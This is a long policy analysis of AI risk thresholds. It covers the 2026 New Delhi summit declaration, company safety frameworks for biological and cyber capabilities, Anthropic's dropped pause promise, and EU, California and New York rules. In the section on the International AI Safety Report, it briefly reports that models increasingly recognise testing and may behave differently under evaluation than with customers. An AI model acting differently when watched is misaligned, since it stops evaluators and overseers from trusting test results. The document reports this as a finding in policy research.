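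The Global Call for AI Red Lines had suggested that states use the summit to endorse some initial red lines, but the New Delhi declaration prohibits nothing. It also doesn't mention the earlier summits, referring only to unnamed "existing international and other initiatives." In Paris, governments had at least noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul.

### The passage on security

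The declaration has a short section for each of the summit's seven themes, which the Indian hosts called chakras. The section closest to thresholds is "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the governments "recognize the importance of" four things:

- security in AI systems
- "industry-led voluntary measures"
- the adoption of technical solutions
- "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest"

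A company's safety framework is an industry-led voluntary measure, so a company could read the wording as approval of the thresholds it sets for itself. A government could just as well cite "policy frameworks" to support a law that sets thresholds. The wording allows both readings because the governments did not choose between voluntary and legal thresholds.

The governments also did not define "security" when they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The word could mean protecting a model from thieves and hackers, or protecting the public from what the model can do. At Seoul, ministers had named specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

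The declaration does not mention misinformation, surveillance or dangerous new pathogens, though news coverage could give the impression that it deals with such dangers. An AFP report, carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), called the declaration's tone on AI safety cautious and listed those three as the reporter's own examples of the risks.

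The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the fairly short text. Governments mostly "take note of" the summit's products, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a playbook on workforce training. The strongest wording comes at the end, where they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations for realizing the benefits of AI", which doesn't require them to do anything specific.

As in Paris, negotiators had settled the relevant wording before the leaders met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, has the same section on security as the final text, word for word. The Council labelled the draft "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, which may have dealt with safety differently.

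### The working group and its "AI Safety Commons"

A working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" prepared this part of the summit. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired it, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. Shortly before the summit, Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* reported that the group had to deliver a "trusted AI commons" and a "global governance framework for AI". Thresholds would have fitted most naturally into the framework, but Transformer found few details of what it would contain.

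The plan had looked slightly different two months earlier. The programme for a meeting of the group on 11 December, IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), called the first project an "AI Safety Commons". It would be an open collection of materials for countries in the Global South, possibly made up of:

- datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models)
- tools and frameworks
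- best practices
- governance protocols

The programme included people with relevant expertise, such as the founder of MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, and panellists from Britain's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. The organisers also scheduled closed discussions on the commons and on AI governance guidelines, each for about 20 people in the room.

By February, the project had become the Trusted AI Commons. In the declaration, governments described it as a voluntary platform for "technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices" and did not mention governance protocols. The global governance framework also seems to have shrunk. The declaration refers to a "voluntary guidance note", and IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the organisers' list of results, includes a "Guidance Note on AI Governance" but no global framework. The protocols may have moved into that note.

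The new names may have helped India win American support, because the US delegation opposed anything called global governance. Singh and colleagues interpret the commons as a sign that India remained committed to discussing safety, even though it did not push for the word "safety" in the declaration.

### Could the Trusted AI Commons carry thresholds?

The Commons was still unfinished when governments recognised it. On 17 February, the OECD, the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Mistral and others invited developers to submit open-source AI testing tools by 31 March. Selected tools would go into an existing OECD catalogue and help shape the "forthcoming" Commons, according to the OECD.

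The organisers compared these tools to the free antivirus software that made early personal computers safer for ordinary users. Their examples of untrustworthy AI were systems that give biased medical advice, produce inappropriate content or invent legal precedents. A hospital or court would want to detect these common failures before buying a product, but they are quite different from the severe risks in the Seoul pledge.

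A collection of tests could still support thresholds, because a capability threshold can be a score on a benchmark. If the Commons had a reliable test of how well a model solves virology problems, for example, a government could require extra safeguards for any model that scores above a certain level. The section on best practices could also include example thresholds for countries to copy, such as those the Berkeley team wrote.

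There are several obstacles:

1. **Each country would choose its own limit.** The declaration describes materials that everyone can "adapt to their contexts". That makes sense for a test of medical advice, because diseases and health systems differ. A threshold for help with a pandemic pathogen loses much of its value if some countries set it far higher than others, since the pathogen could cross borders.
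2. **Some tests cannot be public.** Detailed questions about making pathogens could help an attacker. Developers could also train their models on published questions, or train them to do badly on purpose.
3. **Most users would see only the finished product.** The Seoul ministers wanted thresholds for risk before safeguards. To check one, a tester needs a version of the model without its safeguards, which a company is unlikely to give to anyone who downloads a tool from the Commons.

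The Commons is therefore better suited to helping countries measure ordinary failures than to setting limits on frontier models. It could include thresholds only if a government or another body wrote them first.

### What the companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* includes Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI among the signatories. Singh and colleagues also list Amazon and count thirteen signatories in total.

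The companies made two promises. They would publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, and they would improve testing in different languages and cultures, especially under-represented ones. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* said the usage information should help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity.

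At least six of the thirteen had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. The stated purpose of those commitments, in the text archived by AGORA, was "safe and trustworthy AI". The table compares the two sets of promises.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, later 20 | 13 |
| What they publish | A safety framework | Aggregated information on how people use AI |
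| What they test for | Severe risks | Performance across languages and cultures |
| Limit on risk | Each company sets thresholds for intolerable risk | None |
| If a test goes badly | More safeguards or, if these are not enough, no development or deployment | No consequence specified |
| Role of governments | They may give input on thresholds and receive sensitive details | They can use the published information to make policy |

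The New Delhi promises did not cancel the earlier ones, so a company that signed both still had a voluntary commitment to set thresholds. The newer promises could help it meet that commitment. A safeguard that blocks questions about pathogens in English is of little use if it fails in Hindi or Swahili, and multilingual tests could reveal such failures. Usage data could help analysts estimate how many people try to misuse a model, which is one of the hardest parts of applying a risk threshold. But the companies had agreed to collect the data for labour policy, and totals for jobs and productivity would not show attempted misuse.

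Indian officials had wanted the data for that purpose. Before the summit, Abhishek Singh, who heads the government's IndiaAI Mission and was one of the main organisers, told Transformer that the data would help governments plan "skilling and reskilling". He wanted it to resemble the usage data that Anthropic already published.

Supporters valued the language promise for its own sake. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) called it the first of its kind and credited it to years of research and advocacy, while noting that it was not binding. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* welcomed the emphasis on usage data and multilingual models but wrongly attributed both to the declaration, which covers neither. Both come from the company commitments.

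Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed the commitments but wanted more. Hours after the announcement, he said they did not address "how risks are assessed before deployment" or how to hold companies accountable when something goes wrong, according to LatestLY's *AISC, DGA Group Convene Industry Leaders to Address Frontier AI Safety*.

### The 2026 International AI Safety Report

Scientists described the same gap in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in the month of the summit. They write that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. A company can therefore set a threshold, test its own model and conclude that the risk is acceptable without anyone else having to confirm it.

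The experts define risk thresholds as "quantitative or qualitative limits" that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks and trigger specific action when a model exceeds them. They say the limits for general-purpose AI depend on a combination of capabilities, impact, computing, reach and other factors. This broad definition also covers what other researchers call capability thresholds and compute thresholds.

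The previous edition, a year earlier, had listed sensible thresholds among its open questions. The experts now saw some progress, because companies had begun to write down criteria for accepting risk. They still considered it "challenging" to set appropriate thresholds, especially for risks with wide effects on society. They observed that companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through policies and everyday practice, and that some companies judge a new model only by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing models.

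They also reported that models are increasingly likely to recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave differently in tests than with customers. Human testers can also miss weaknesses, so a clean result does not prove that a model is safe.

The experts noted that red lines are difficult to agree on and to enforce. These difficulties are a reason for governments to be careful, which is compatible with the declaration's phrase about "deepening our understanding." But a government could have an independent body check companies' decisions before solving every measurement problem. The New Delhi governments could have suggested such checks without agreeing on a single number.

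### Who endorsed the declaration

Free Malaysia Today reported that the Indian government delayed publishing the declaration from Friday 20 February to Saturday to collect as many signatories as possible. Countries kept joining afterwards, which probably explains why the published totals differ.

Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on the Saturday. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the combined total as 88 that evening. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU.

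The foreign ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a United Nations agency. One of the essays by Singh and colleagues gives 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which seems to count the two organisations twice.

Of the 27 countries that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list. The EU signed both texts.

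| Seoul signatories | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 20 countries, including France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea | Signed | Endorsed |
| Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom, the United States | Did not sign | Endorsed |
| Nigeria | Signed | Not on the list |
| Türkiye | Did not sign | Not on the list |

China and Russia also endorsed the declaration. It was the first main text since Bletchley to have both American and Chinese support, and its endorsers included the home governments of all sixteen companies that made the original promises at Seoul. Those governments' agreement on thresholds would have mattered most, but the declaration placed no limits on their companies.

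Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration makes its refusal to sign the Paris statement harder to interpret as a protest over thresholds. Britain had wanted more on national security in the Paris statement, but the New Delhi declaration has only a few general words on security and nothing on weapons. British priorities may have changed in the year between the summits, or it may have been easier for Britain to join because the United States did.

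### The American position

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation. He told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, White House transcript). He spoke on 20 February, before the declaration came out (AFP, 2026, *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*, Daily Tribune).

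Kratsios welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" in the summits' names but wondered whether the change was more than cosmetic. He thought too many international forums, such as the UN's dialogue on AI governance, still had an atmosphere of fear. In his view, a focus on "safety and speculative risks" reduces competition, protects dominant companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

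Kratsios used nuclear power as a warning, calling it a source of abundance that countries had neglected for decades. Advocates of thresholds often use the same industry as a model, because its regulators set public limits on risk. The two views are partly compatible, since a country can have sensible limits on reactor accidents and still build too few reactors. A threshold that almost no model could meet would support his argument, while one that stopped only models able to coach a novice through making a pathogen would preserve nearly all the benefits he described.

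His concern about developing countries applies less to a limit that covers only the most powerful models, because most developers of those models are American or Chinese. Such a limit could still affect a start-up in Nairobi indirectly, if it delayed or raised the price of a model the company wanted to use.

Kratsios said that policies to protect the public interest, including regulation, were necessary to earn people's trust in AI, and he mentioned children, workers, censorship and intellectual property. But he wanted governance to be local and rules to apply to particular sectors and uses. This approach is hard to reconcile with thresholds for frontier AI, which apply to a general-purpose model before anyone has decided what to use it for. It also conflicts with the Seoul plan for governments to work on thresholds together, which the previous American administration had signed.

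On the same Friday, the United States and India signed a separate declaration promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", the Oman Observer reported. The next day, the United States also supported the main declaration.

The declaration contained little for the Americans to object to. Washington had reportedly wanted the Paris statement to leave out the United Nations, existential risk and AI's environmental effects. The New Delhi text does not refer to the first two, and on the third it mentions only AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. It also omits the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris. The governments also promise to respect national sovereignty and describe nearly all of the declaration's initiatives as voluntary.

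### Was safety dropped, or was development finally put first?

Critics believed the summit had abandoned the purpose of the series. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She considered American support a bad sign because it suggested an industry-approved agenda that did not meaningfully protect the public.

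The declarations' wording supports part of this criticism. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi. These counts cover only what governments were willing to write, which leaves out some of what they discussed.

Before the summit, Abhishek Singh insisted that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table". He also told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that, over two years, "the worst has not come true". Two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the newest models are safe, because they did not exist for most of that time. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

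Even so, Transformer expected New Delhi to be slightly better than Paris for safety, because it had a working group on the subject. Away from the declaration, civil-society groups held a roundtable on 18 February called "Redlines to Baselines", recorded in IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* (2026). The Future Society, which had helped launch the Global Call, was one of the organisers. Two days later, another session covered the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026).

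Supporters of the summit judged it by a different standard. It was the first in the series held in the Global South, and Singh and colleagues argue that it addressed questions that earlier meetings had neglected, including who controls the computing power and data that AI depends on, and how AI can reach people whom existing technology serves badly. They reject the idea that development is secondary and can wait until safety is settled. They see the large number of endorsements as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major technology negotiation.

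The summit produced some practical results for these countries. Twenty-five countries and organisations endorsed the voluntary charter on access to AI resources. A separate collection, the Global AI Impact Commons, records projects that have worked and what another country would need to copy them. One project is a system for Indian courtrooms that its developers are now trying out in Africa. A health ministry with a small budget may find such a record more useful than a threshold for models it could never build.

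Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) were less convinced that the summit had put developing countries first. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, they saw a continuing trend of these countries offering their land, resources and populations to help others expand AI. Abhishek Singh's list of aims included "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world", which is a commercial goal for one country.

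People who work on AI safety in the Global South did not see safety as competing with development. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that the field's failure to include these countries in the conversation was "a flaw". Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agreed, and planned to launch a research network on AI safety in the Global South at the summit. Countries that import AI have their own reason to care about thresholds, because they depend on tests by foreign companies and governments.

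Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative doubted that one meeting could serve both purposes. She saw little incentive for an AI superpower to discuss national security with countries far behind in developing the technology. She and her co-authors had proposed a small group of leading AI countries and companies to work on the most advanced models, and a broader group to work on public benefits. The small group would have a better chance of agreeing on thresholds, but most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration would have no say in them.

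## Where have thresholds been set instead?

Companies have set most thresholds for frontier AI in their own documents. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require the largest developers to have thresholds but let them choose the level. The United Nations has created two bodies that can discuss the subject, but neither has a mandate to set limits.

### How many companies published a safety framework

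Ten of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR lists twelve frameworks, and the other two are from Magic and Nvidia, which joined the commitments after Seoul.

| Status in December 2025 | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
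| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices.

The same ten companies had published something before the Paris summit closed, if xAI's draft counts. Six of them published in the first ten days of February 2025, so the summit deadline seems to have had some effect. According to METR's count ten months later, none of the other six signatories had followed.

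Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked each company against the full text of the promise and reported on 19 February that most of the sixteen had fallen short on at least one component. It named Mistral, which had published nothing, and Meta and xAI, which had published documents.

The missing frameworks matter most for Mistral and Zhipu.ai, which release models that anyone can download and that the companies cannot later withdraw.

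### Three companies' thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds for biological weapons. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company does |
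|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "non-novel" weapons | Significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Blocks dangerous answers, limits exemptions to trusted users and protects the model from theft |
| Anthropic, "novel" weapons | Replace the "world-leading specialists" a well-funded team would otherwise need to design and use a new weapon | Extends protections of at least the same strength to more uses, and advises policymakers on detection and response |
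| OpenAI, "High" | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Releases the model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and protects it from theft |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production process without people | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
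| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Help "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Protects the model from theft, and releases it only if an internal body accepts the safety case |

The lower thresholds are similar. A model that could guide a biology graduate through producing a known pathogen would probably cross Anthropic's first threshold, OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold. All three companies would then add safeguards and could still release the model.

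The higher thresholds differ more. If a model could help a team with millions of dollars design a pathogen worse than the one that caused COVID-19, OpenAI's framework calls for halting development until the company has worked out which safeguards would be enough. In the same case, Anthropic promises wider use of its existing type of protection. It also describes a much stricter standard, with security good enough to stop most operations by leading state hackers, but only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

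OpenAI and Anthropic both use a fixed baseline for some comparisons. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures novel weapons work against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline avoids the gradual build-up of risk that the Berkeley team warned about.

None of the three states its threshold as a number. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Two honest testers could therefore disagree about what words such as "significantly" or "meaningful" require.

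Companies have sometimes dealt with this uncertainty by adding safeguards before they were sure a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic introduced its stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold then in force. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, also without definitive evidence. Both companies released their products with the added safeguards.

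### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Three days after India published the New Delhi declaration, Anthropic withdrew the firmest promise in its framework. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had publicly promised that it would neither train nor deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause if it could not have those measures in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

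Anthropic (2026) announced the replacement, version 3.0, on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for every frontier developer. The recommendations are more demanding than the company's own plans, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its argument is that the danger to society depends on all the companies building frontier models, so a careful company that stops may only let less careful ones set the pace. The company that stops would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

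The argument is strongest when several companies have equally dangerous models, because an attacker refused by one could go to another. It is weaker when one company is ahead. If only Anthropic had a model that could design a new pathogen, withholding it would keep everyone from using it for that until a competitor caught up. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others proceed without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

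The current policy still has two cases in which Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably advanced model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

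Both cases apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that pass its threshold for automating AI research. A model that passed only the biological thresholds would not trigger either promise. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

The company can still pause voluntarily. It added a sentence saying so in April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, and writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. But the option to pause is not a threshold, because no particular finding requires the company to pause.

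The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they publish the changes and the reasons, and Anthropic published both. That flexibility probably does not extend to making the promise to stop depend on what competitors do, since stopping was the main consequence the companies had accepted.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, must both approve the report. These arrangements give outsiders more to read than a simple threshold would, but the company still decides whether to go ahead.

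Anthropic revised the policy seven times from January 2025 through July 2026, according to its log and the changelog in version 3.4.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Added a threshold for substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state; split the threshold on AI research in two |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Stopped requiring its security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders |
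| February 2026 | 3.0 | Replaced the promise to pause |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarified the AI research threshold and its freedom to pause |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Revised the AI research threshold again; limited the promise to share unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees |

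Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December 2026. Some of the revisions correct real problems, and a policy that nobody updated would soon be useless. But frequent revision makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to a threshold fixed in advance.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already taken competitors' behavior into account. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind describes its protections as recommendations for the industry, which would work for society only if other developers adopted them too. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in April 2025, whereas Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

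### Two thresholds that companies reached in 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two to announce that a model might have passed one of its highest thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company had also just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

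Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the finding. Its *Path to Astra* reports that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI required stronger safeguards and prepared the model for release.

Because of the threshold, OpenAI tested for the capability, published the result and spent money on safeguards. But OpenAI had also written the threshold, judged the evidence and decided which safeguards were sufficient, while rewriting the rules.

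By late September, OpenAI wanted something closer to aviation practice. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial, error and reward. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

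Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to accelerate progress further.

Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing and their methods become three times as efficient. Effective computing then grows ninefold:

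3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one, so the growth is:

9 × 9 = 81

A company has to estimate what progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe, so reasonable people can reach different answers from the same data. This happened in November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public data from Anthropic, agreed that the catastrophic risks from models as of 15 July were low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

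Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. A reader of the public report would not guess that the figure was so close to two. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

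On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had now met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not attribute it to any current model. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress shows up in test results. But, as Zinner points out, outsiders have not seen enough of the forecasts to check the decision.

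The announcement committed Anthropic to the plans in its policy, including ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Outside reviewers must also examine its risk reports, but the policy does not require the company to stop.

On 30 November, however, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause on release protects the public from misuse of a new model, but it does less to address the danger this threshold is meant for, which comes from the company using its models internally to build better ones.

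In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants legislation to slow it instead, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. OpenAI has also proposed common rules, according to a news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would agree on a series of limits and show at each one that their safeguards work before going further. OpenAI did not suggest a level for the first threshold, and neither had the governments that planned at Seoul, two and a half years earlier, to work on common thresholds.

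### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union has gone furthest in turning company frameworks into legal duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to meet the AI Act's requirements for models with systemic risk. Independent experts led the drafting, and Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs.

A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a framework and to define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk, or other suitable criteria where tiers would not work. The code's requirements for the tiers are more exact than anything in the Seoul texts:

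- The company must define them by what a model can do, though it may add other measures, such as an estimate of risk.
- They must be measurable.
- At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached.
- The company must explain how the tiers show whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin.

If the risk is unacceptable or soon will be, the company must take appropriate measures, which may include withholding or withdrawing the model. It may proceed only once it has judged the risk acceptable.

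Each company sets its own thresholds. The EU's AI Office receives the company's framework and can question it, so the choice is no longer entirely private, but the code sets no common limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen. It does require every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first two cover the examples of severe risk that ministers gave in Seoul.

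Signing is voluntary, but a provider that refuses, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies with the underlying law. The law's duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mistral signed the code, but METR found no published framework from the company in a December 2025 count. The code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office, but they need only publish a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. European regulators may therefore know more about some companies' thresholds than the public does.

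### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how the company defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk".

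Legislators defined a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. This definition is half of a risk threshold, because it sets the severity of the harm but gives no probability beyond requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The company decides which capabilities are dangerous enough to count.

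The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company publishes it. This may encourage companies to write vague thresholds, which are harder to violate than exact ones. A company can also legally weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, a rule similar to the one companies had accepted at Seoul.

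Companies can also keep their legal and voluntary thresholds in separate documents. Anthropic notes that its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense and that it deals with SB 53's definition elsewhere. The company's legal requirements are therefore in the other document.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish frameworks with their own thresholds and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

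The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, was stricter. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if the company's own framework allowed the release. The ban did not set a numerical threshold either, but a court could have judged a release by a standard that the company had not written. The amendments Hochul negotiated removed the ban.

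| | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the threshold | Company, with the AI Office able to question it | Company | Company |
| What the company must do at the threshold | Proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable | Follow its own framework | Follow its own framework |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
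| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The promises companies made in Seoul probably had some influence on these rules. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for all three sets, and California's legislators noted in SB 53 that major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their first versions before the Seoul summit, so the summit did more to spread the practice than to create it.

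The ministers' pledge has had much less visible influence. The AI Act required the drafters of the European code to take "international approaches" into account, which could include the Seoul statement, but ministers had made no proposals for them to take up. SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, drew on recommendations from an expert group convened by California's governor, which emphasised transparency. None of the three texts contains the Berkeley team's 25-point test or another group's numerical limit on help with weapons.

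### Proposals in Washington

The US federal government has no comparable law. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

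Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, all still pending on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would let the government block dangerous models, which could move the final decision from the company to a regulator. None of the laws in California or New York does this.

### The United Nations and the Geneva summit

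In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the two bodies that the Paris signatories had supported. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The panel has 40 experts, including Maria Ressa, who announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and Bengio. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can assess the evidence for a threshold, such as how reliably tests detect dangerous knowledge of pathogens, but it isn't their job to recommend where governments should set it.

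The dialogue brings together governments and others to discuss subjects including safe and trustworthy AI, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The meetings end with a co-chairs' summary that governments do not negotiate or adopt. The red-lines campaign had hoped that the July meeting would define a set of limits, but the General Assembly had not given the meeting a way to do so. Willing governments could still use the meetings to find partners for a separate agreement.

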